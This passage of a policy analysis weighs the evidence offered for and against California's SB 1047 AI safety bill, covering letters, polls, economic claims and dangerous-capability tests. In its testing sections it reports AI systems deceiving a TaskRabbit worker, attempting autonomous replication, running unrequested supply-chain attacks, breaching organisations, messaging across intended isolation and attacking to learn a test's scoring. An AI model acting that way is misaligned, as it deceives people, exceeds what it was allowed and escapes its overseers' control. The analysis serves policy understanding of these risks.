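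Two other prominent opponents made even fewer claims that could be checked. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) in July that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI and that "unfortunately SB-1047 is not one of them". According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, he preferred narrower measures, such as rules on deepfake pornography and watermarks on AI-generated material. The same article reports that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, suggested that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI. These remarks are opinions about what the law would do and include no facts about how dangerous the models were.

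### The letters from Congress

Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, was her party's senior member on the House science committee. Her 7 August letter to Wiener contains the most direct argument by an opponent about the evidence for danger (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, citing in a footnote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. She also cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had recommended monitoring open models for now instead of restricting them.

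Lofgren's two sources were relevant, but both concern open models, while her sentence covers advanced models in general. The agency's advice to watch for risks also assumes that risks might appear. More importantly, the bill's supporters agreed with Lofgren that there was a lack of evidence that existing models had caused mass harm. The sponsors said that no existing model could cause such harm, and they wanted developers to test larger ones.

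Her stronger point was that developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations they would need to judge with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. If the tests did not work, a law requiring them might produce paperwork and a false sense of safety.

Eight House Democrats from California then wrote to Newsom on 15 August, urging a veto. Lofgren signed with Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy". They also thought the bill "skewed" towards extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks", at the expense of demonstrable harms such as disinformation and deepfakes. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI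 Bill* reports that they called it "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on a state bill.

Wiener had already answered the complaint about neglected harms in his reply to Lofgren. He listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination, election material and the labelling of AI content, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those. This seems a sufficient answer, since a bill on bioweapons does not have to cover deepfakes if the same legislature is addressing them in other bills.

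By 19 August the Assembly had amended the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), the two members of Congress most active on it, wrote again, telling the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". They left their objection to the kill switch out of the body of this letter and added more footnotes. One cites congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Another cites a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe as evidence of disagreement within the field of AI safety.

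In a third footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo cite *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper that they say "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities. These are abilities that small models lack and that seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. The paper argues that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the task. If a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, its score can stay near zero while it steadily improves, then jump. The paper does not show that larger models lack these abilities. If abilities do grow steadily, a developer has a better chance of seeing a dangerous one coming, which, if anything, makes the bill's testing requirements look more useful.

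Their argument about weapons was better. They argued that someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials and equipment, which they thought the federal government should control. Few of the other letter-writers tried to explain how an attack would work. The argument is also compatible with the supporters' fear, since if a model makes the knowledge easier to get, preventing an attack depends more on the physical controls.

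In reply to Lofgren's first letter, Wiener gave the fullest list of sources on danger that any supporter offered in these exchanges. He cited a New York Times column, a Bloomberg feature on AI and biological weapons, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4, Amodei's Senate testimony and two documents from NIST, the federal standards institute. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and said that such tools had "gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

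This is an improvement on the committee analyses, because a biologist was now speaking about biology and a tester about tests. But the case reached Lofgren largely through journalists. "Quite good" is a rating with no stated criteria, and it leaves open whether the model gave the tester anything that a library would not have. Wiener called this "substantial evidence", but it was a good reason to ask for the test results.

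### How much the disagreement could settle

Experts' reputations could not settle whether the governor should sign SB 1047, though both sides appealed to them. Senator Wiener's office advertised the support of the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time", Hinton and Bengio. Lovely's *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* quotes a statement from the other side, in which the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi described Li as California's top AI academic. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work, yet Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it.

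Eminent people took both sides, so a legislator could safely conclude that the available evidence did not force informed people to agree, and could reject any claim that everyone who understood AI supported the bill or that they all opposed it. But the disagreement did not show how likely a catastrophe was. A legislator could not infer a 50 per cent chance from an even split among famous scientists, or zero risk from two opposing letters.

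Signatures are also a poor way to measure what a profession thinks. About 120 people signed the employees' statement, but that number means little unless we know how many others saw it and declined. Those who declined may have disagreed with it or feared for their jobs. A survey of a defined group of researchers would have measured opinion better, though it too would have shown only what people believed. None of the professors, Anthropic, Li, Lofgren or Wiener cited such a survey in these letters and articles.

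Anthropic and Lofgren disagreed less about the facts than the tone of their letters suggests. Anthropic thought that most existing systems could not yet cause catastrophic harm, and Lofgren saw little evidence that they had. Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field", and Lofgren wrote that its science was in its infancy. Lofgren concluded that the Legislature should put the bill aside for further study. Anthropic thought the immaturity of the science was a reason both to avoid detailed rules and to push companies to develop the science. More data on the models of 2024 would not have settled their disagreement, because they differed on who should bear the risk while the science developed.

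Li and Bengio made conflicting factual claims about the bill's effect on open-source development, and neither offered any data. Li said the bill would devastate it, while Bengio said that claims of stifled innovation did not "hold up to scrutiny".

The opinions were not independent either. According to Lovely, the members of Congress and Pelosi prominently cited Li's article. A coalition of trade groups and think tanks then listed the members' letter as the first reference in its own veto request, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Newsom could have mistaken these documents for four or five separate expert judgements against the bill, when the later ones relied on the first.

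### Alleged conflicts of interest

Li's article did not mention her stake in the industry. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported after the veto. Lovely writes that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. According to Lovely, Fortune did not disclose this when it published Li's views, and neither did the members of Congress who cited them.

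In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and presented this as a source of "keen insight" into the technology. Wiener had accused the firm of fearmongering, and the firm replied that its concerns were substantive and that anyone could find the flaws in the bill's text.

For claims about the text, this is a fair reply. Whether the July bill required a developer to shut down other people's copies depends on its wording, regardless of who invested in Li's company. A financial interest matters more when readers have to take an author's word for something. They had to do so for Li's predictions about open-source and academic research, so Fortune's readers should have known about the company. The same caution applies to LeCun because he worked for Meta, which opposed the bill and released its Llama models openly.

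The main charge against the bill's supporters was that regulation suits large companies. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could "influence regulatory processes to protect their power". The charge most obviously applies to Anthropic, a large developer that came to favour the bill. But OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it benefited them, and Anthropic spent most of its July letter asking for weaker enforcement. Anthropic might still have gained from a law that made its existing practices compulsory for its rivals. It came close to saying so in its letter to Newsom, where it complained that some companies had not adopted such policies.

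Other connections were political. According to a note under Bengio's article, Wiener's office "facilitated" it, so the article was part of the campaign for the bill rather than a spontaneous reply to Li. Fortune (2024) mentioned a report that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might one day run against her daughter. Pelosi had called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her family's prospects may help explain why she spoke up, but she could still have been right about the bill.

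### The public polls

Both sides could cite polls to claim public support. Wikipedia's article on the bill lists the poll questions and results, but not the sample sizes. Every sponsor of the polls in its table had taken a side on the bill or favoured regulation in general.

| Sponsor and pollster | Date | Respondents | What the pollster told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation | Late August 2024, the third of three polls | Californians | Developers would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions | About 70% support |
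| Economic Security Project, whose California arm co-sponsored the bill; poll by YouGov | After the Legislature passed the bill in late August 2024 | Registered voters across the United States | Developers would have to test for catastrophic dangers and add reasonable safeguards | 78% support; 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill; poll by David Binder Research | 2024 | Californians | Almost the same as YouGov's wording | 77% support |
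| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 2024 | Not stated | A new agency would control AI development, and small start-ups could face large fines | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

The AI Policy Institute asked about a law under which developers would "conduct safety tests" and be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm "and they did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents could answer "Support", "Oppose" or "Not Sure". YouGov named the catastrophes, which included "shutting down the power grid, or creating biological weapons". A company whose model could do such things would have to add "reasonable safeguards", a requirement that few people would be likely to oppose. Neither pollster mentioned a cost, a risk to open-source software or any other argument against the bill in these questions.

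The Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, told respondents that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It said small start-ups might owe "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "orders from state bureaucrats", and that "some say" such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. It did not mention safety tests or the catastrophic harm the bill was meant to prevent.

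The Chamber's wording was also less accurate than its opponents'. SB 1047 tied its cap on fines to the cost of training compute, so a company could owe tens of millions of dollars only if it had trained a model that cost around $100 million or more. Small start-ups don't typically spend that much. The bill included a new regulator until the August amendments, but developers would have written their own safety protocols and would not have needed the regulator's approval to release a model.

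Support was 50 percentage points higher in YouGov's poll than in the Chamber's. Differences in who answered and when could explain some of that gap. But David Binder Research and YouGov described the bill in nearly the same words and found 77 per cent support among Californians and 78 per cent among voters nationwide. Where people lived made almost no difference, so most of the gap probably came from the wording. A pollster could have tested the effect of wording by giving each description to a random half of one sample.

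Support also seemed to grow over the summer. The AI Policy Institute's three polls found 59 per cent support in July, 65 per cent in early August and 70 per cent in late August. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the ranges around the July figure (53.8 to 64.2 per cent) and the late August figure (65.8 to 74.2 per cent) do not overlap. However, Wikipedia's article gives the wording of only the third poll, and answers to these questions are so sensitive to wording that a small change could account for the 11-point rise.

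The bill's sponsors later counted 77 per cent of California voters as part of the coalition behind SB 1047, which overstates what David Binder Research found. Its respondents approved of a favourable three-sentence description of the bill, and many may never have heard of it before. Their answers are decent evidence that Californians wanted companies to test powerful AI models for catastrophic dangers, and the Chamber's poll is decent evidence that people dislike heavy fines on small businesses. Most people probably hold both views. Neither poll was evidence of whether a model was dangerous or whether a start-up would ever have paid a fine.

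## Had any test shown that AI models could help cause mass harm?

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, several groups had tested AI models for danger, which gave better evidence than opinion polls or lists of signatures could. No model gave someone the means to cause mass harm in any of the tests that the two sides cited in their main documents on the bill. The models mostly failed at dangerous tasks or gave patchy help with them. But the testers doubted that later models would fail in the same way, and the case for the bill depended heavily on that doubt.

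### The tests behind the "warning signs"

In a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Wiener said existing models showed "warning signs" of danger in larger ones, but he did not name the tests behind this claim. The Center for AI Safety used the same phrase in its letter as a co-sponsor, which may suggest what he meant. The letter mentioned a warning about a financial meltdown from Gary Gensler, who chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, and a call by American and Chinese scientists for "red lines" in AI development. It also mentioned recent demonstrations of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long series of actions without human oversight. The fourth item, a quote from the testing nonprofit METR, was the only one that came from safety testing.

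METR wrote that developers of models more capable than GPT-4 and Claude now needed to check that those models could not "replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm". A model would replicate autonomously if it got money, rented computers and ran new copies of itself on them, which could make it very hard to shut down. METR, which began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had looked for this danger in GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

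According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. OpenAI added that ARC could not fine-tune the model or test the final version, and would need further experiments to reach a reliable judgement.

In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It claimed to have poor eyesight and got a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. This is probably the strongest candidate for a warning sign in the tests. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account of the test, reports that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring a worker. On longer tasks, GPT-4 made things up and its plans often failed. So GPT-4 could deceive a stranger when a task called for it, but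 it could not have carried out the whole scheme alone.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a more systematic study for METR. The researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to targeted phishing, which means tricking a particular person into giving up their login details. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. METR thought it very unlikely that casual users could get these models close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning.

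Even so, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests were "not adequate to rule out" the ability in near-future agents. They expected that even fine-tuning unrelated to replication could make the existing models much more competent agents. They also would not rule out the ability in a next generation of models with, for example, 100 times the effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more operations. SB 1047's threshold was about ten times the compute of the largest models of early 2024, so the first covered models would probably have fallen within the range that worried METR.

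METR's statement therefore fairly summarized its own work, and the Center for AI Safety quoted it fairly. But the statement called for testing future models, and it gave legislators little evidence of what those tests would find. The tests behind it also covered much less of the bill than the words "catastrophic harm" suggest. Replication was not one of the bill's critical harms, though a model that copied itself might have gone on to cause one. In these tests, METR did not examine whether GPT-4 could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.

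### Tests of help with weapons

For evidence on weapons, supporters relied mainly on work by Anthropic. Both Anthropic and Wiener cited Dario Amodei's July 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect against attacks. He said AI models could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He saw this as a first sign of danger and thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

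Anthropic published its own short account of the study, "Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety", the same month. It reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours probing the company's models and found indications that larger models were more capable. Wiener's sentence about warning signs in current models and danger in larger ones fits this study better than it fits METR's, though he did not say which he had in mind.

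Amodei came closer than any other participant to offering evidence of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. But Anthropic published no scores and no comparison with a group of people who had only the internet. Secrecy was reasonable because a detailed report might help an attacker, but it meant legislators had to trust Anthropic about how often the models gave useful answers and how useful those answers were.

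Wiener also cited OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. More than 50 outside experts had helped OpenAI understand the model's risks, including those involving weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone develop a weapon, but that the model could save time by providing hard-to-find public information. This did not help Wiener's case much, because the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere might have applied to a model that only made public information faster to find.

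On 12 September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and rated it a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's scale ran from low to critical, and its rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model. The "OpenAI o1 System Card" reported that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI did not think the model enabled non-experts to create one, because they would lack the laboratory skills. Bengio told the Financial Times that if OpenAI's models had indeed reached medium risk, passing legislation like SB 1047 was even more important and urgent.

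Bengio could reasonably point to the rise in OpenAI's risk rating, because the company had rated GPT-4o, its previous leading model, a low risk in biology. But the finding was modest, because a model that helps experts adds fewer potential attackers than one that helps novices. There are far fewer experts, and they need less help. OpenAI's published tests also graded the model's answers rather than comparing experts with and without o1, so they could not show how much o1 would have improved anyone's plans.

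### Marginal risk and missing evidence

Opponents could fairly ask of all these tests how much the model increased the risk. Suppose that one in a thousand people who try to build a weapon with a search engine succeeds. If one in a thousand also succeeds with a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is zero, however alarming its answers look. If three in a thousand succeed, the chatbot has tripled the risk. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to give some people the model and others only the internet, and compare the results. None of the published METR, Anthropic and OpenAI tests that supporters relied on included such a comparison.

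This gap gave some support to Lofgren's complaint, in the letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass harm. She cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who reviewed research on the misuse of open models, including for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. That conclusion supports Lofgren's sentence read literally, but it does not show that the risk was small. Too little work had been done to know, which was equally awkward for people who were sure that the models were dangerous and people who were sure that they were not.

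Her other source was the July 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024), a comparison by the law firm Fenwick, summarises the agency's advice as collecting more evidence before regulating open models, and notes that SB 1047 was not specifically directed at such models. The bill would have required the largest developers to collect evidence, so the agency's advice is an odd argument against it.

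Opponents could answer that a state can gather evidence without threatening anyone with penalties. Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have held roughly this view. They praised the public reporting requirements that Wiener had added in August, because the reports would reveal more about advanced models and "their true risks", but they objected to the bill's "core functions", for which they saw no sound evidence. A law that only required developers to test their models and publish the results would have avoided much of this objection.

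SB 1047 already contained a version of the opponents' test, because it only counted harms to which a model had made a difference. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed excluding harm from any information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", but noted a flaw in this wording. The information might be online only because another advanced AI model had produced it, so each new model would look harmless compared with what earlier models had already made public. The enrolled bill avoided this by comparing a model's output only with sources other than covered models.

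Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build weapons. If California stopped someone from releasing an open model, someone else could release it in another state and Californians could download it. Wiener had already told Lofgren that the duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Few American companies that can spend $100 million on training a model would stop doing business in California to avoid testing it. Lofgren and Eshoo's argument is stronger for foreign developers that do no business in the state, because Californians could still download their open models.

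Lofgren kept to her standard after the veto. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes her as saying that any AI risk framework "should be based on empirical data". She did not say how much data would be enough, or what a test would have to find before she would support a law like SB 1047.

### What a failed test can show

Researchers get a null result when a model fails a test, or when people who have the model do no better than people who don't. How strongly this suggests that the model is safe depends partly on how many times the researchers tried.

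OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has convenient numbers for an example, although neither Wiener nor Lofgren cited it in their letters. GPT-4o scored zero in 100 trials of tasks related to autonomous replication, and zero in 10 trials of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. Suppose that the model has some fixed chance p of succeeding in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, we can set this expression equal to 0.05, the usual cut-off in statistics, and solve for p:

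- After 10 failures, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.
- After 100 failures, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent.

So a model that fails ten times in a row might still succeed about a quarter of the time. METR's 2023 study made even fewer attempts, running each of its four agents once per task. If we treat the agents as equally capable, which they were not, four failures at a task are consistent with a success rate of up to 53 per cent.

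Whether 3 per cent is reassuring depends on how easily the task can be repeated. Someone who tries 100 times, with a 3 per cent chance each time, has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Many cyberattacks are easy to repeat because a program can do it at little expense. Making a weapon in a laboratory is harder to repeat, since each failure may waste months of work and expensive materials, and may attract the police.

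More trials would narrow the range, but only for the same model with the same tools and instructions. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, for example, whereas anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. A model can also score zero even if it completes part of a task. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, GPT-4o completed some steps of the replication tasks, so a small improvement at the step where it usually got stuck might have turned many failures into successes.

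Null results still have some value. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to help a model do something dangerous and it fails hundreds of times, we should worry less about that model. How much an alarming result should worry us also depends on the testing. A few expert-level answers about biology do not show how often a model gives such answers, or whether a novice could tell them from wrong ones.

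### Tests of models that did not yet exist

Supporters could also reply that tests of GPT-4 were irrelevant because the bill was aimed at much larger models, none of which was yet known to exist. This is a good answer to anyone who thought SB 1047 was unnecessary because existing models were harmless. But by the same reasoning, tests of existing models could not by themselves show that larger ones would be dangerous, and supporters had no other models to test. Supporters could also make the same argument every year. If a developer tested a model trained with 10^26 operations and found nothing wrong, they could reply that this did not show a model trained with 10^27 would be safe.

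The case that future models could help cause mass harm is more convincing if test results show a trend. If each model in a series does better than the last on the same test, researchers have a reason to expect the next to do better still, even if every model so far has failed. Anthropic claimed to have seen something like this in biology, and OpenAI's rating also rose from GPT-4o to o1. But two ratings are weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic did not publish a series of scores that legislators could have checked.

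Without such a series, legislators had to choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the risks of each in their analysis of SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, quoting an international report led by Bengio. Early safeguards "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but if a government waited and capabilities improved suddenly, it might be unprepared or too late to act.

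This supports SB 1047's testing requirement better than its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Testing a covered model that turned out to be harmless would have taken the developer some time and money, but it would have produced the data that both sides lacked. The ban depended on developers having tests good enough to recognise an unreasonable risk, and Lofgren was probably right that these did not yet exist.

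### What later tests found about weapons

Developers have since tested much more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. "Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections" explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. In one small trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans of those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet.

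In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Its "ChatGPT agent System Card" said the company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. By June 2026, Anthropic was less tentative about a newer model, Mythos 5. "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" said that without its safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A state working group also pointed to evidence of chemical and biological risk, in a report that Senator Wiener's office quoted when promoting SB 53.

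These findings concern the first of the bill's critical harms, mass-casualty weapons. They are stronger than any evidence supporters could cite in 2024, but they are mostly companies' judgements about their own products. When a company adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, that does not show the danger is real.

The best experiment on novices had less alarming results. In February 2026 the research group Active Site published "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology", a randomised trial in which 153 novices in a real laboratory attempted tasks representing the skills needed to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks,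 but none of these differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only about nine people completed the core series, so by a rough calculation AI could have done anything from lowering the completion rate by 9 percentage points to raising it by 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 5 to 10 per cent, the trial would have needed about 430 people in each group. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

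The results of Anthropic's small trial and Active Site's larger one are compatible. Anthropic graded written plans, while Active Site's participants had to work with living cells and laboratory equipment. A model may be much better at improving a plan than at helping someone carry it out. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar argument when they called for controls on physical tools.

### What later tests and incidents showed about cyberattacks and autonomy

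The evidence has changed more on cyberattacks, which bear on the bill's second category of critical harm. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, again as a precaution, according to its "GPT-5.3-Codex System Card". In September, it said in "Path to Astra" that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top of its scale. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model that can do this could plausibly cause the damage to critical infrastructure that SB 1047 described.

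The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off ("GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests", The Next Web, September 2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked to. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs. The tests were simulated, so the attacks harmed no one.

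Amodei forecast that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. Two years later, his forecast looks right for cybersecurity. It is still unclear for biology, because Active Site found no significant benefit for novices and Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5 concerns attackers who already have ample resources.

The institute's results also bear on the bill's third category, harm from models acting with limited human oversight. AI agents had already broken into real systems before the institute published these results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's "Brief independent investigation" of the episode, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of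 them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures the same month. Three of its models had breached three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

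Three years earlier, METR had watched agents fail at most of a dozen much simpler tasks but had still warned developers to check the next models carefully. The break-ins make that warning look wise. Wiener has also raised the issue again, now with more evidence. In a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases, he and other state lawmakers called the behaviour of AI models "a warning shot to us all" and urged the leading developers to agree on a pace of development that outside parties could verify.

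None of the reported break-ins was itself a critical harm, because no reported death toll or damage figure comes near the bill's threshold. The bill's 72-hour reporting rule would have been more relevant, since it also covered incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm before anyone was hurt.

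## What were the dollar figures for harm and for cost based on?

Legislators had to weigh the damage SB 1047 might prevent against the burden it would impose. Supporters wrote a figure of $500 million into the bill's definition of critical harm without giving a source for it. Opponents predicted that compliance costs would be high and that many companies would leave California, but they mostly gave no figures.

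### The $500 million threshold

In the March 2024 text, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime that a model committed autonomously counted only if it caused at least $500 million of damage. Neither the bill nor the two long committee analyses explain how Wiener arrived at that sum. Senate Judiciary Committee staff used it to reassure members that the bill was narrow, writing that "the level of potential carnage required" was substantial. They did not compare it with the damage from any past attack.

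It would have helped to compare the $500 million threshold with the damage from a past cyberattack. US officials put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, at about $10 billion, or twenty times the threshold. Attackers could evidently do $500 million of damage without advanced AI. The threshold doesn't indicate whether AI would make such attacks more common.

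The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted Wiener to remove the $500 million damage threshold. In its letter to the Senate committee, it called the threshold "remarkably high" and wrote that it would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". It argued that a developer should properly assess any model that could help someone attack critical infrastructure, whether or not the damage would verifiably exceed that amount.

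A developer might find in a laboratory test that its model can break into a control system that water companies use. The damage from a real attack would still depend on how many companies use the system, how quickly they notice the attack and how long repairs take. The same ability might cause $5 million of damage in one attack and $5 billion in another.

But the institute's remedy would have created a worse problem. It wanted to remove the threshold for autonomous crime as well as for cyberattacks, and the March text covered any conduct that would be criminal if a human did it. A model that could steal $50 on its own might then have had a "hazardous capability". A law about catastrophes needs some lower limit, and a round number can serve as one even if nobody derived it. Developers would have had to judge whether enormous damage was a realistic possibility, which is hard, but they would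 not have had to tell a $490 million attack from a $510 million one.

The institute also noticed that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties, however much property it destroyed. A radiological bomb that killed few people but made a business district unusable for years could have qualified only under the vaguer clause on comparable harms. Wiener never changed this. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the $500 million figure but fixed the opposite gap by counting cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties, even if they did little damage to property.

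### What compliance would cost

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers and burden them "without commensurate gains in safety". By June they were predicting "high compliance costs" and saying that the bill made AI business "too risky in California". The associations gave no figures for any of this in the passages that staff quoted, although they would need some idea of both the costs and the safety gains to know that the gains were not commensurate.

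Their reasoning was plausible. A company that does not know what a law requires will pay lawyers to find out and may take more precautions than it needs to. Senate staff had also called some of the bill's language "arguably overly vague". This vagueness might have made compliance expensive, but it does not show whether a developer would have paid $500,000 a year or $50 million.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". They pointed out that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. They also thought the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines.

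These are reasons to expect a bearable cost, but neither staff nor the Chamber had an estimate. The $100 million floor shows that the companies affected would have had plenty of money, but it doesn't show that compliance would have been cheap. A $5 million safety programme, for example, would have added 5 per cent to the computing bill for the cheapest covered model.

Anthropic was in a better position to judge, because it already ran a similar programme. But Amodei's tentative view that the amended bill's benefits outweighed its costs was an overall judgement rather than a calculation. Anthropic was also not a typical developer. It had already written a safety policy, so it would have faced a smaller extra cost than a rival starting from nothing. Its view is decent evidence that a large, well-prepared company could tolerate SB 1047, but weaker evidence about the cost to everyone else.

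### The Encina Advisors analysis

*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), by the consultancy Encina Advisors, made opponents' most detailed economic case. The six-page paper was dated 12 August, three days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted on the bill. It named no client, but readers could see that its publisher, the California Chamber of Commerce, was leading the campaign against the bill.

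Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047. It based this on published figures for the size of the industry and a list of ways the bill might create legal uncertainty. It did not survey companies about their plans, estimate what compliance would cost, or check whether companies had left after California passed earlier technology laws. It did not say how many companies or jobs the state would lose, explaining that the industry was "nascent" and the loss therefore difficult to quantify. This difficulty was a good reason to give a wide range or make a less confident prediction.

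Most of the paper's figures describe what California had to lose:

| Figure | What it measures | Problem as evidence about SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 50 companies | Californian companies on Forbes's 2024 list of promising private AI companies | Most companies on such a list do not train models costing $100 million |
| $27.4 billion, or 52.6% of the world total | Investment in Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023 | No estimate of how much would leave |
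| 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages | Research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology | Includes a great deal of work unrelated to AI |
| $1.86 billion in state income tax | Tax from those same workers, assuming that they all filed as single | Same as above |
| $17.6 billion in capital gains tax | All such tax in California in 2023 | AI companies' share not given |

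Newsom later used the first figure in his veto message. It is a fair sign of California's importance to AI, which nobody disputed.

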